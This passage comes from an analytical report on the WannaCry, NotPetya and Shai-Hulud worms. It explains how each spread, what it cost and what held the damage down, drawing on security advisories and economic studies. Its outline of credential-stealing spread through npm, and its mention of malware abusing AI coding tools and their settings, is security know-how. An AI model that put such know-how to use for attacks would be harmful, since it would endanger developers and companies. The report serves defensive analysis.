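Halstead and Righetti combine the 14 to 16 million contacts with Kryptos Logic's guess of "tens of millions" to suggest that WannaCry might have infected 50 to 200 times as many machines without the kill switch. The low end of that range compares a count of contacts, many of them repeated, with a count of machines. Using 2 to 3 million machines instead gives a factor of about 10, and using 727,000 gives about 3.

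Even the cautious ratio of 3 makes the kill switch decisive. These ratios could be too low, because a copy that quit could not infect anything else. They could also be too high, because people would have reacted more strongly to locked screens than to a worm they couldn't see. In June the kill switch stopped about 275,000 infection attempts at one American hospital in two days, and Neino thought the hospital was probably still unaware of them.

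### A ransom the authors could not track

WannaCry's creators intended to give each victim a separate bitcoin address so that they could tell who had paid. According to SecurityWeek, Symantec found a timing bug that left the worm with only three addresses for all victims. Check Point Research noted on 14 May that the addresses had received more than $33,000, but nobody had reported getting files back. Analysts quickly told the press that paying was pointless.

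*WannaCry Ransoms Suddenly Leave Attackers' Bitcoin Wallets* (Meyer, 2017) reports that the attackers withdrew around $140,000 in August. At $300 each, that is fewer than 500 ransoms. Dark Reading's *WannaCry* compares the early takings with the $209 million that the FBI said ransomware had earned in the first quarter of 2016.

The payment bug reduced the attackers' income but did not protect victims. It probably made the damage slightly worse, since people who would have paid for their files could not get them back that way. A few victims recovered files through weaknesses in the encryption.

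The evidence that WannaCry's authors worked for North Korea is fairly strong. Soon after the outbreak, a researcher found that an early version of WannaCry shared an unusual function with malware from the Lazarus group, which investigators had linked to North Korea. Kryptos Logic pointed out that somebody could have copied the function, but Symantec also found three pieces of Lazarus malware on the February victim's network, which copying explains less easily. The US government publicly blamed North Korea in December 2017 and charged a North Korean programmer in 2018.

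### Which machines were safe from WannaCry

The worm's version of EternalBlue worked only on Windows 7, Windows Server 2008 and older systems. It did not work on Windows 10 or on machines with the March patch. Microsoft (2017) says that most computers install security updates automatically, but some users and companies delay them.

On the day of the attack, Microsoft also released a patch for Windows XP and other old systems that it no longer generally supported. Microsoft's *Customer Guidance for WannaCrypt attacks* (2017) calls this a "highly unusual step". The patch probably prevented few WannaCry infections, because about 98 percent of infected machines ran Windows 7, according to Kaspersky data in Dark Reading's *WannaCry Hit Windows 7 Machines Most*.

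In Kryptos Logic's tests, the exploit either failed on Windows XP machines or crashed them before the worm could install itself, which may explain why XP machines escaped infection. The exploit was unreliable even on Windows 7, where the worm needed several attempts, and the worm stopped trying an address after five. These faults must have slowed the spread, though nobody has measured by how much.

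Halstead and Righetti cite an estimate that 400 million computers in use ran Windows 8 or older. WannaCry had encrypted well under a tenth of a percent of them when Hutchins registered the domain. Even if owners had patched nine in ten of those computers, the worm had encrypted well under 1% of the rest, so it was far from running out of vulnerable machines.

### How NotPetya got in and spread

The attackers behind NotPetya planted a back door in M.E.Doc, an accounting program that Ukrainian firms used to file their taxes, and sent the worm to companies through it instead of releasing it to the internet at large. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) says that most companies operating in Ukraine got infected. That seems too high, but the program gave the attackers a way into a large part of the country's economy.

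Once inside a company, NotPetya spread to other machines in two main ways. It used EternalBlue against those without the patch. It also used Mimikatz, a tool already common among hackers, to find administrators' login details in a computer's memory, and with these it could log in to patched machines. One badly maintained computer could therefore expose a whole network of well-maintained ones. Columbia SIPA notes that millions of systems still lacked updates after WannaCry. But even full patching might not have protected a company with M.E.Doc, because the worm arrived through that accounting program and needed no exploit to get in.

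NotPetya spread within networks and did not search the wider internet for new ones, but a multinational company's internal network crosses borders. According to Halstead and Righetti, the worm reached the Danish shipping company Maersk because a single computer in its Ukrainian business had M.E.Doc installed. From there it spread through Maersk's offices and port terminals around the world.

NotPetya encrypted the index that a computer uses to find the files on its disk, so the machine could no longer start. The attackers demanded a ransom but had made no arrangement for decrypting anything. They apparently never meant to return any files, whereas WannaCry's victims could not buy theirs back because of a bug.

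### What NotPetya's authors wanted

In February 2018 the British and American governments attributed NotPetya to the Russian military. The White House described it as part of a Russian effort to destabilise Ukraine. The British government said that the ransom demand disguised an attack meant to disrupt, and that the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors.

In October 2020 a US grand jury indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over NotPetya and several other attacks. No court has tried the six men, but the accusation matches the two governments' attribution of NotPetya. The attackers' choice of a Ukrainian tax program is good independent evidence that they were targeting Ukraine.

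It is harder to say whether the attackers also wanted to hit foreign companies. Crosignani and colleagues write that the attack spread abroad "inadvertently". The Irregular Warfare Initiative, a research group, counts victims in more than 60 other countries and cites reports of damage in Russia, which the attackers presumably did not want. But they must have known that foreign companies with Ukrainian offices used the same software, and they did nothing effective to keep the worm inside Ukraine. Craig Williams, a security researcher at Cisco, told the journalist Andy Greenberg in 2018 that the attack was a political message to companies doing business in Ukraine.

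NotPetya's creators seem to have aimed at Ukraine and accepted whatever damage it did elsewhere. About a quarter of the infections were in other countries, according to data from the security company ESET that Halstead and Righetti cite, but those countries bore most of the financial cost.

### What the two worms cost

The most careful estimate for NotPetya comes from Crosignani and colleagues, economists at the New York Fed and the Federal Reserve Board. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 news articles for listed companies that the worm had hit directly, leaving out firms in Ukraine and Russia. They found eight with usable data, whose reported costs add up to $1.8 billion:

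| Company | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million |
| FedEx | $400 million |
| Maersk | $300 million |
| Mondelez | $180 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser | $117 million |
| Nuance | $92 million |
| Beiersdorf | $43 million |
| WPP | $15 million |

These costs include lost sales as well as repairs. The advertising company WPP suffered relatively little damage because it had never fully connected its computer systems, so the worm could not reach all of them.

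The economists then looked at 233 customers of the eight companies. They compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of firms in the same country, industry and size group that did not buy from any of the eight. Relative to those firms, the customers' profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3 percent of their assets. Only customers with four or fewer suppliers in the affected industry had measurable losses. The eight companies' own suppliers had no significant losses. The economists estimate from these results that customers lost $7.3 billion, about four times the direct cost.

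The comparison is good evidence that customers suffered, but the dollar figure is much less certain. The standard error on the 1.3 percent is 0.6, so the data fit anything from 0.1 to about 2.5 percent. The conversion into dollars is also puzzling, because the paper's averages imply that the customers together owned about $9 trillion of assets, and 1.3 percent of that would be about $117 billion a year. The published $7.3 billion is instead close to 1.3 percent of their combined profits. The economists call their figure conservative, but applying the average effect to the largest customers would probably exaggerate the loss, because the comparison weights all firms equally, regardless of size.

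Another problem Halstead and Righetti raise is that a company's loss may be a competitor's gain. If a customer moved business from Maersk to another shipping line, the world lost less than Maersk did. The estimate also omits Ukrainian companies, governments and hospitals. Halstead and Righetti made a second estimate from the Ukrainian finance minister's claim that NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of its GDP. They worked out a cost per infected machine, adjusted it for income in other countries and arrived at $2.6 billion worldwide. The head of Ukraine's cyber police called such calculations "rather arbitrary". Halstead and Righetti give more weight to the economists' work and conclude that NotPetya cost about $10 billion.

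Nobody has made a comparable study of WannaCry. The English health service is the best-documented victim, yet one estimate of the cost there is £6 million and another is £92 million. Halstead and Righetti extrapolate from the lower figure to about $1 billion worldwide. Their upper bound of $4 billion assumes that WannaCry did as much harm to each of 230,000 machines as NotPetya did, about $17,000. WannaCry probably did less harm per machine, because it left the operating system working and encrypted mainly documents and other data files.

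### Maersk's surviving server

Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, which took ten days. Staff handled much of the company's work by hand in the meantime, and shipping volume fell by only about 20 percent.

Maersk's recovery depended on an accident, which Greenberg described in *Wired* in 2018. Large companies keep their user accounts and access rights on servers called domain controllers. Maersk had about 150, each holding a copy of the same data so that the others could replace it if it failed. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once, and NotPetya wiped every one it could reach. Maersk had backups of most of its other servers but could not find one of a domain controller.

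One controller in Ghana had survived because a power cut had taken it offline before the worm arrived. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, and none of the local staff had a visa for Britain. So one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the controller's hard drive to a colleague, who took it to the recovery centre in England.

Without that server, Maersk would have had to rebuild its accounts and access rights from scratch. No published estimate exists of how long this would have taken. If it had tripled Maersk's losses, it would have added $600 million. If customers had lost four dollars for each extra dollar Maersk lost, as in the economists' estimate, the outbreak's total damage would have risen by $3 billion, or about 30 percent, so the power cut was not decisive for the outbreak as a whole, though it may have been for Maersk.

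### What held each worm back

| Limiting factor | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Partial | Decisive |
| Errors | Decisive | Absent |
| Luck | Decisive | Partial |
| Defense | Decisive | Partial |
| Vulnerable population | Partial | Absent |

The main limit on WannaCry's damage was the error in its kill switch. Its creators' aims did little to limit the damage, since they had already given it a harmful payload and let it attack any address. A payload like NotPetya's would have raised the cost per machine by at most a factor of four on Halstead and Righetti's figures, and probably by less.

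The timing of the registration was a matter of luck. Researchers routinely looked up unregistered domains, and Huss was reading the same code that afternoon, so someone would probably have registered the domain by the next day even if Hutchins had not. But with infections doubling every 1.2 hours, a four-hour delay would have meant ten times as many, and even at half that growth rate, three times as many. Offices on the US west coast had not yet opened when Hutchins registered the domain.

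The March patch was also decisive against WannaCry. RMS suggested that without it, ten times as many Windows 7 machines might have caught the worm. That figure is only a guess, but the growth equation also implies a large effect. The number of vulnerable machines partly limited the worm. An exploit that also worked on Windows 10 would have had more targets, but many of those machines would have installed the patch automatically.

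The patch helped less against NotPetya because the worm could log in to patched machines with stolen passwords. A company may also have to stop work when a tenth of its machines fail, so protecting some of its computers does not reduce its losses proportionately. Separating networks, as WPP had in effect done, worked better. There is no sign that coding errors noticeably limited the damage, and outsiders could not stop the worm by registering a domain.

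NotPetya reached only a small share of the world's Windows computers because its creators chose a Ukrainian tax program as the way in. This report therefore attributes the limit to the attackers' aims, not to a shortage of vulnerable machines. If they had also let the worm attack random internet addresses, as WannaCry did, it would have found many machines to infect. In June, Kryptos Logic's servers were still recording contacts from unpatched machines all over the world, and each of those machines could have given NotPetya a way into the network it was on.

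The attackers' aims explain much of the difference between the outbreaks. WannaCry's attackers wanted ransom money, so they had a reason to hit everyone and to leave computers working well enough to display a demand. The worm reached many unrelated organisations as a result. NotPetya's attackers wanted to disrupt Ukraine, which gave them a reason to enter through Ukrainian software and make recovery impossible. NotPetya therefore did more harm to each machine and often took down a whole company. These aims do not explain why WannaCry stopped after seven hours, since its attackers gained nothing from that. They are also a weak guide to who gets hurt, because NotPetya did most of its financial damage outside Ukraine.

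## Shai-Hulud, 2025-2026: a worm in a software registry

Shai-Hulud, a worm that appeared in September 2025, used a software registry to spread through hundreds of packages, whereas NotPetya reached its victims through a single Ukrainian accounting program.

The registry, npm, is the main public source of JavaScript packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that programmers build into their own software. A program often depends on many packages, which programmers' tools download automatically. GitHub, which runs npm, can delete a package for everyone at once and cancel the access tokens that programmers use to publish packages.

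### Stolen credentials instead of a software flaw

CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes how the worm spread:

1. Somebody installs an infected package, and a script inside it runs automatically.
2. The script searches the machine for credentials, such as access tokens for npm, GitHub and cloud services.
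3. It sends them to the attacker and also posts them on GitHub in a public repository, a folder for a software project.
4. If it has found an npm token, it logs in as that developer, adds the worm to the developer's other packages and publishes them as new versions.
5. Other people install the new versions.

None of these steps required a flaw in the victim's software, so a fully patched computer was as exposed as an unpatched one. Updating promptly raised the risk, because the newest version of a package was the infected one. The worm could steal secrets from a machine without an npm token, but it could not spread from that machine through npm.

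### The first wave

GitHub was notified of the worm on 14 September, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Krebs on Security (2025) counted at least 187 infected packages on 16 September, some of them from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA put the number at over 500. The same day, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing Supply Chain Attack Involving npm Packages* (2025) still gave a figure of over 180, which was probably out of date.

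ramimac.me's *Shai-Hulud* (2025) reports that at least some of the tokens that started the outbreak came from an August attack on Nx, a programming tool. It also describes an elementary mistake in the worm, which sent stolen credentials to a free web service that accepted only 100 requests and soon shut the address down. The attackers could still read many of the secrets in GitHub's logs. Aikido, a security company, says the worm had other bugs, which its authors had to patch.

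GitHub deleted more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm. GitHub claims the worm could have led to "an endless stream of attacks" without timely action by the company and package maintainers. It has an interest in saying so, but the second wave is independent evidence of how much deletion helped.

### The second wave

In November the attackers got in through a project called AsyncAPI. Eriksen's *Shai Hulud 2.0* traces the break-in to a code change that an attacker proposed to the project on 22 November. The project's automated checks ran a script in the proposal, and the script sent the attacker an access token. The attacker withdrew the proposal less than three minutes later.

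The first infected npm packages appeared at 03:16 UTC on 24 November 2025. Packages from the software companies PostHog and Postman followed within two hours. Charlie Eriksen of Aikido recalls in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* that he found an hour's worth of automated malware alerts that morning and recognised the worm. Outside researchers can scan new releases this way because the registry is public.

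PostHog had deleted its infected packages by 09:30 and Postman by 11:30, according to company reports collected in Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025). The npm security team removed AsyncAPI's at 11:46. Each company's packages had been available for five to nine hours. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) dates the last newly infected package to 18:00.

The worm could now infect up to 100 packages for each stolen npm token, compared with 20 in September. It also ran before installation had finished, which Unit 42 (2025), the research group of Palo Alto Networks, says greatly increased its reach. Analysts measured the outbreak in several ways:

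| Count | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 492 | Infected packages, early count | Eriksen |
| 796 | Infected packages, combined from several companies' lists | Datadog Security Labs |
| Over 500 | GitHub users whose data the worm posted, at a minimum | Datadog Security Labs |
| Over 25,000 | Repositories of stolen data, under about 350 accounts | Unit 42 |
| Over 12,000 | Infected machines, by late December | Wiz |

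There were more repositories than machines because the same machine could be infected repeatedly. About 23 percent of the infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the rest were on build servers, which assemble and test software automatically and may download the same package many times a day. If the worm found no GitHub token on a machine, it used one stolen from an earlier victim, so a company's secrets could appear under a stranger's account.

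### Deleting the worm at its source

When GitHub deletes an infected package, even people who have never heard of the worm are protected, because they can no longer download it from npm. Registering WannaCry's kill-switch domain also protected people who had done nothing themselves, but unlike deletion, it depended on a mistake in the worm's code. Code Red's patch protected only the machines whose owners installed it.

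Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* reports more than 25,000 new repositories of stolen data on the first day, but only 100 to 200 a day for the following month. Two packages, one from Postman and one from AsyncAPI, caused over 60 percent of the infections, so removing just those two would have stopped most of the spread.

Deleting infected packages from npm did not remove copies elsewhere. Some companies maintain their own stores of packages, and a few of these kept supplying infected versions for weeks. Those few accounted for about 5 percent of later infections. Over 90 percent came from an AsyncAPI extension for code editors, which the attackers had published in a separate registry called OpenVSX.

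OpenVSX withdrew the infected extension, version 1.0.1, on 26 November. That left version 1.0.0 as the newest available, and editors do not automatically replace an extension with an older version, so the infected one stayed on people's machines until 24 December, when AsyncAPI published a clean version 1.1.0 at Wiz's prompting. Editors installed it automatically, and within five days only a handful of new repositories were appearing each day.

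Victims could also reinfect themselves. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports that the security company Sygnia had worked with firms that used their own infected packages internally. These firms could reinstall the worm when they rebuilt a system.

### Cancelling the stolen credentials

A stolen credential remains useful after the worm is gone. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) warns that attackers can save stolen tokens and use them to start a new outbreak weeks or months later.

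GitHub had already announced that it would cancel an older type of npm token on 9 December. Eriksen suspects that the attackers timed the second wave before this deadline. Over 60 percent of the leaked npm tokens still worked at the start of December, but fewer than 10 percent did by 28 December. The mass cancellation probably explains much of the drop.

No single company could cancel everything the worm had stolen. About half of the leaked cloud credentials still worked in late December, as did more than 200 keys for AI services. Owners mostly had to replace these themselves, one at a time, which is as slow and uneven as patching.

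The clearest financial loss linked to the worm was at Trust Wallet, which makes software for storing cryptocurrency. On Christmas Day, it reported thefts of $7 million through a malicious update to its browser extension. The worm had earlier leaked credentials that could have let somebody publish such an update, and Trust Wallet said with "high confidence" that the two incidents were probably related.

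Quickly revoking access limited another attack. Trigger.dev, a software company, says the worm infected an engineer's machine on the evening of 24 November. An intruder used the stolen credentials to explore the company's systems and began a destructive attack the next afternoon. Staff noticed after about five minutes, revoked the intruder's access four minutes later and had restored all affected branches, or working copies of the code, by that night.

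### Destructive code

The November worm could erase a user's home directory, where personal files are kept, but only if it found no usable GitHub or npm token. Datadog's analysis shows that it first looked for tokens leaked by other victims. Because so many were public, it probably seldom erased files. Revoking those tokens could have triggered some deletions by leaving the worm without a usable token.

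Later versions deliberately made revocation dangerous. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) describes a version from October 2026 that monitors a stolen GitHub token and erases the home directory if somebody revokes it. Security teams usually revoke credentials before cleaning machines, which can trigger the erasure. A company can disconnect its own machines before revoking anything, but GitHub cannot do that for thousands of users. The threat is mainly to developers' own computers, since many build servers run in temporary environments that hold little of value.

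### The outbreaks of 2026

Further outbreaks followed throughout 2026:

- In April, Silva, in *Mini Shai-Hulud Targets SAP npm Packages With a Bun-Based Secret Stealer*, identified four infected packages used with SAP's business software.
- In May, a group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for another wave. Akamai says that this one did not begin with a stolen credential, because the attackers exploited a project's automated workflow.
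- On 1 June, attackers used a Red Hat employee's GitHub account to infect at least 32 packages, according to Unit 42.
- In August, a version called ChainDrop infected more than 400 packages with over two billion installs a month, as Muncaster (2026) reports in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*. TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count, from Aikido.
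- In September, Aikido found an already documented version in four new releases that had passed npm's malware scans, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Is Shai-Hulud back?*.
- On 8 October, the worm appeared in a package from Tensorlake, the case that Cross describes.

GitHub had meanwhile strengthened its defenses, for example by freezing publishing from important accounts for 72 hours after a change of email address (GitHub, 2026). Its automatic update tool now waits three days before proposing a new version, so that researchers have time to find malware in it. Security fixes are exempt, because delaying them would lengthen the patch window.

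Several of the new measures work only if people adopt them. Maintainers can choose to require a second approval before a new version goes out. Version 12 of npm's software disables installation scripts by default, which would have blocked ChainDrop's usual way of starting. After the outbreak, Microsoft advised users to update to that version, so this protection depended on individual users updating, much as protection against earlier worms had.

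ChainDrop could also get around "trusted publishing", a measure that GitHub had promoted since the first wave. Trusted publishing lets a project's build system publish packages to npm without a long-lived token that somebody could steal. But the worm could use a compromised build system to publish infected packages with valid proof of their origin.

### Signs of AI use

Unit 42 concluded with moderate confidence that the attackers had used a language model to write one of the September worm's scripts, based on comments and emojis in the code that a person could also have written. The evidence of AI use is firmer for the earlier Nx attack. Unit 42 says that malware used AI command-line tools to look for useful information on victims' machines.

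AI tools also became targets. ChainDrop could add files to a project's settings for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the code editor Visual Studio Code, so that opening the project in either could restart the worm. The Tensorlake version stole Claude settings along with cloud credentials. According to the published analyses, the worm follows a fixed program and does not use a model to decide where to spread.

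### What limited the damage

Defenders stopped most of the worm's spread in November 2025 by deleting the infected packages. If the packages had stayed available for even a few more days, the worm would probably have reached several times as many machines. New infections would have slowed anyway as the worm kept returning to the same build servers, but they would hardly have fallen by 99 percent, as they did after the deletions.

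The attackers' aims were probably decisive in limiting the damage too, though the evidence is thinner. Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, told Decipher (2025) that the first wave stood out because it stole infrastructure credentials and did not target cryptocurrency. Eriksen mentions a theory that the attackers wanted to show how fragile the software supply chain is. The theory is based partly on a username that seems to refer to the *Dune* novels. The Trust Wallet theft suggests somebody wanted money, but the worm had published its victims' credentials, so the thief may not have been the worm's author.

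Whoever held the credentials could have done far more harm. The November wave affected more than a third of the 100 largest American companies, according to Wiz, and Unit 42 lists ransomware and the deletion of live systems among the possible uses of stolen cloud credentials. They may have held back partly because they lacked time. The intruder at Trigger.dev was first active 17 hours before the destructive attack, and few groups could have given hundreds of companies that much attention.

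The number of vulnerable machines was probably decisive in November too. The 492 packages on Eriksen's list had 132 million downloads a month, about a fifteenth of ChainDrop's figure. Packages as popular as ChainDrop's could easily have exposed several times as many machines, though not 15 times as many, because build servers download the same packages repeatedly.

The worm's own errors partly limited the damage. In November it often published packages that lacked its main file and so could not infect anyone. Eriksen thinks this reduced the impact. Wiz found that the file meant to hold secrets from cloud storage was always empty, apparently because a failure with any one cloud provider stopped the collection from all of them. The worm still found many cloud credentials elsewhere on the machines.

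Luck made no noticeable difference to the damage. The November wave happened to start on a Monday, when people were at work to deal with it. On a weekend, they might have responded more slowly, but fewer developers would have been installing packages.

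## How much each factor held damage down across the outbreaks

Across the eight outbreaks, the author's aims were decisive more often than any other factor:

| Outbreak | Aims | Errors | Luck | Defense | Vulnerable population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Decisive | Made it worse | Absent | Partial | Decisive |
| Code Red version 2, 2001 | Decisive | Partial | Absent | Partial | Decisive |
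| Slammer, 2003 | Decisive | Absent | Partial | Partial | Decisive |
| Witty, 2004 | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial | Decisive |
| Conficker, 2008-2009 | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Decisive | Partial |
| WannaCry, 2017 | Partial | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Partial |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Decisive | Absent | Partial | Partial | Absent |
| Shai-Hulud, November 2025 | Decisive | Partial | Absent | Decisive | Decisive |

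Aims were decisive in six outbreaks, the size of the vulnerable population in five and defense in three. Errors and luck were each decisive only in WannaCry, although an error also crippled the first version of Code Red for a week.

Aims and population often appear together because aims mostly limited the harm to each machine, while a small population limited the number of machines harmed. More harmful aims or a larger population would have multiplied the damage.

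The ranking of aims above population is uncertain. The only evidence that aims limited the damage is the missing payload in Slammer's case and, in Shai-Hulud's, what the holders of stolen credentials did not do. If aims did not limit the damage in either case, population leads aims five to four. Errors and luck rank well below both either way.

The population of vulnerable machines was decisive in limiting damage in all four outbreaks up to 2004, and defense was decisive in none. In the four outbreaks since, defense was decisive in three and population in only one. Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya used flaws in Windows itself, so they had many machines to attack. By then defenders could also protect many machines at once, through measures such as automatic updates and agreements with domain registries.

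### Seventeen major worms

Eight well-documented cases may not be typical. Halstead and Righetti studied 17 major worms released between 1999 and 2017. They took the list from an earlier version of a dataset that Johansmeyer presents in *Rewriting History* (2026). It includes only worms that hit a significant number of companies and had a public damage estimate of $800 million or more. Five of the worms in the table above are on the list: Code Red, Slammer, Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya.

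Only four of the 17 damaged data. They were WannaCry, NotPetya and two email worms: ILOVEYOU, which corrupted documents in 2000, and SirCam, which could delete files under certain conditions. Halstead and Righetti also tried to work out what each author wanted. Some worms count in more than one row here because their motives are unclear:

| Apparent aim | Clear cases | Possible cases |
|---|---|---|
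| Money | 4 | 2 |
| Damage to particular targets | 2 | 2 |
| Widespread destruction | 0 | 4 |
| Proof of hacking skill | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 5 | |

The four possible cases of widespread destruction are Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser. Only ILOVEYOU damaged data. Melissa and Sasser did harm by flooding networks with traffic. An author who controlled half a million machines and wanted widespread destruction could have done much more, so these authors may have wanted something less than destruction.

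Halstead and Righetti argue that the five worms whose creators' motives are unknown were probably written to cause destruction or to display skill, since the creators had no obvious way to make money from them. Displaying skill seems the more likely motive, because SirCam is the only one of the five that damaged data.

Five of the 17 worms used what Halstead and Righetti call an elite exploit, one that needs no action by the user, gives extensive control and works on widely used software. Only WannaCry and NotPetya combined such an exploit with a payload that damaged data, and both used the same exploit, which had been leaked from the NSA. So most of the worms' creators either could not build the most dangerous kind of worm or did not want to.

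ILOVEYOU infected about 50 million machines, far more than WannaCry and NotPetya together, and corrupted files, but it caused no lasting catastrophe. This suggests that something other than a harmless payload limited the harm to each victim.

### Doubtful damage figures

The damage figures behind the list are poor. Johansmeyer, a researcher at the University of Kent, found 93 estimates for 24 costly cyber events, including the 17 worms. Many came from popular "worst viruses" articles that gave no method. When estimates differed, he chose between them partly by judgment, and he describes his figure for one early virus as little better than guesswork.

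Some damage figures are implausible. The dataset puts the damage from Mimail, a 2003 email worm, at $8.9 billion before adjusting for inflation, but Halstead and Righetti give about 21,000 infected systems, which would mean more than $400,000 each. For Melissa, Johansmeyer rejected the FBI's $80 million as an outlier and chose a figure of more than $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti report that estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion at a single congressional hearing in 2003.

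Johansmeyer responds that most of the likely bias is upward, because security companies and publishers gain from alarming numbers. Smaller true losses would strengthen his conclusion that cyber events have cost little compared with natural disasters. His argument is reasonable for the total, but the figures can't show which worms were worse or how much damage any one limit prevented.

### Why major worms became rarer after 2004

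Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared from 1999 to 2004, about two a year. The other four appeared from 2005 to 2023, about one every five years.

Halstead and Righetti think the decline is real even though the damage figures are inflated, because they see no reason why the inflation should have changed over time. One possible reason is that Johansmeyer relied on estimates by a single security firm, mi2g, to choose the figures for Klez, Swen, SoBig and MyDoom. These four worms date from 2001 to 2004 and account for more than half of the dataset's total losses. If mi2g's estimates were unusually high, more worms from those years would have passed the $800 million threshold.

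Infection counts are better evidence of a decline. Six of the 13 early worms infected a million machines or more, but no worm on the list has done so since Conficker in 2008.

Improvements in email filtering and software updates both fit the timing. Ten of the 13 early worms spread at least partly by email. Microsoft introduced a new email filter in 2003, which blocked over 90 percent of spam by 2004, and Google now claims to block more than 99.9 percent. Microsoft also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, explicitly in response to worms, and in 2004 it made automatic updates the default in Windows XP. Halstead and Righetti report that the share of users with up-to-date systems then rose from 5 to 90 percent.

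In the growth equation, cutting the unpatched share of computers from 95 to 10 percent shrinks the vulnerable population, and therefore the growth rate K, by a factor of 9.5. A worm that would have doubled every 20 minutes would then take more than three hours. But patching helps only against flaws that already have a patch, and it did not always reach 90 percent of computers. Some 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch about three months after its release.

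Patching has probably become faster since then. In 2021, when attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft's Exchange mail server, owners had patched 80 percent of servers after ten days and over 92 percent after 23 days. Halstead and Righetti caution that the attacks may have led owners to patch faster than usual. For widely used software in general, they think it plausible that 90 percent of machines get a patch within two weeks to three months.

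Writing a successful worm also became more work. Halstead and Righetti cite a study of malware code which found that average development effort rose from about one person-month in 2000 to ten in 2018. The same researchers estimated that ILOVEYOU took two person-weeks. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of state-level skill.

A change in attackers' aims could also explain part of the decline. Only one of the 13 early worms was clearly written to make money, compared with three of the four later ones. Criminals who want money have good reason to attack chosen companies instead of releasing worms, which attract attention and are hard to control. If most attackers moved to more profitable work, better defenses explain less of the decline.

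The 2017 leak helps to separate these explanations. It gave everyone a powerful exploit, and two major worms followed within about ten weeks. This suggests that the lack of such exploits had been holding some attackers back. But both worms came from states, and no lone hacker or criminal group launched a major worm with the leaked tools. Either the rest of the work was still too hard for them in the few months before most machines had the patch, or they no longer wanted to release worms.

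### How fast filtering has to be

Email filters and patches work before an outbreak. Once a scanning worm is loose, operators have to block its traffic, and Moore and colleagues calculated in *Internet Quarantine* how quickly. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and ten probes a second from each infected one, and counted the infections after 24 hours. They compared two methods:

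- Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines known to have the worm. It kept infections below 1 percent only if the network blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection.
- Content filtering blocks any traffic that contains the worm's code. It achieved the same result with a delay of up to two hours.

The 20-minute limit follows from the growth equation. With these numbers, K is about 0.00084 a second, so an infected machine takes an average of 1/K, or about 20 minutes, to find its first victim. If the network cuts it off sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. Content filtering allows more time because filters can use a single description of the worm to block every copy. This advantage disappears if the worm rewrites its code for each new machine.

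Operators have less time to stop a faster worm. In the simulation, content filtering had to start within two minutes to stop a worm that sent 1,000 probes a second. Slammer sent probes faster but had fewer targets, so its growth rate, K, was only slightly lower than the simulated worm's. Operators would therefore have had two to three minutes to stop Slammer, but their first substantial response came after two or three hours.

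These results assume that every network takes part. With a two-hour delay, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines when customer networks in three-quarters of the internet's separately run systems filtered their traffic. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers held infections under 5 percent. But when the worm sent 100 probes a second, even the 100 largest providers could not keep infections below 18 percent, however quickly they reacted. They covered 99.7 percent of the routes between networks, and the worm spread over the rest.

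The simulations support the conclusion that filtering restored service during the early worm outbreaks but prevented few infections. They are less relevant to NotPetya, which spread inside company networks, where an internet provider could not have blocked it.

### Worse versions of the 2017 worms

Halstead and Righetti estimated the damage that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya could have done in 2017. They used three rough calculations of their own and a set of scenarios that Lloyd's published in 2019:

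| Method | Estimated damage |
|---|---|
| WannaCry spreads for 2 to 13 more hours | $6 billion to $3.9 trillion |
| The whole world loses 0.5 percent of GDP, as Ukraine reportedly did | $408 billion |
| Owners replace 5 percent of the world's computers | $25 billion |
| Lloyd's scenarios | $85 to $193 billion |

The third figure seems to be wrong. Five percent of 2 billion computers is 100 million, and replacing them at the assumed $500 each would cost $50 billion.

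The WannaCry calculation assumes no kill switch, no installed patches and infections that keep doubling every 1.2 hours. After 13 more hours, it gives 444 million infected machines, more than the 400 million that could catch the worm. The growth equation gives about 205 million at that point, because half of all successful probes would by then hit machines that already had the worm. This correction matters only near the end, since after the first six of those hours the worm would have infected about 2 percent of its targets and hardly slowed down.

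Defenders' response would probably matter more. Thirteen more hours would have brought the outbreak to its twentieth hour, and by then people would have been disconnecting machines and installing the patch. Halstead and Righetti think this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. A worm could avoid some of the response by waiting to encrypt files until it had spread widely, but such a worm would be harder to write.

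Assuming a constant doubling time could also understate how fast a worm would spread. WannaCry infections doubled every 1.2 hours when many machines already had the patch. If the patch had protected nine machines in ten, each infected machine would have infected others ten times as fast without it, and infections would have doubled about every seven minutes.

The other questionable assumption is that every infection costs the same. Once a company has had to stop work, losing its remaining machines adds much less to the total cost. Cleaning 100 million machines also costs less than 100 times as much as cleaning a million, because people can reuse the same methods. For these reasons Halstead and Righetti also consider damage above $100 billion less plausible.

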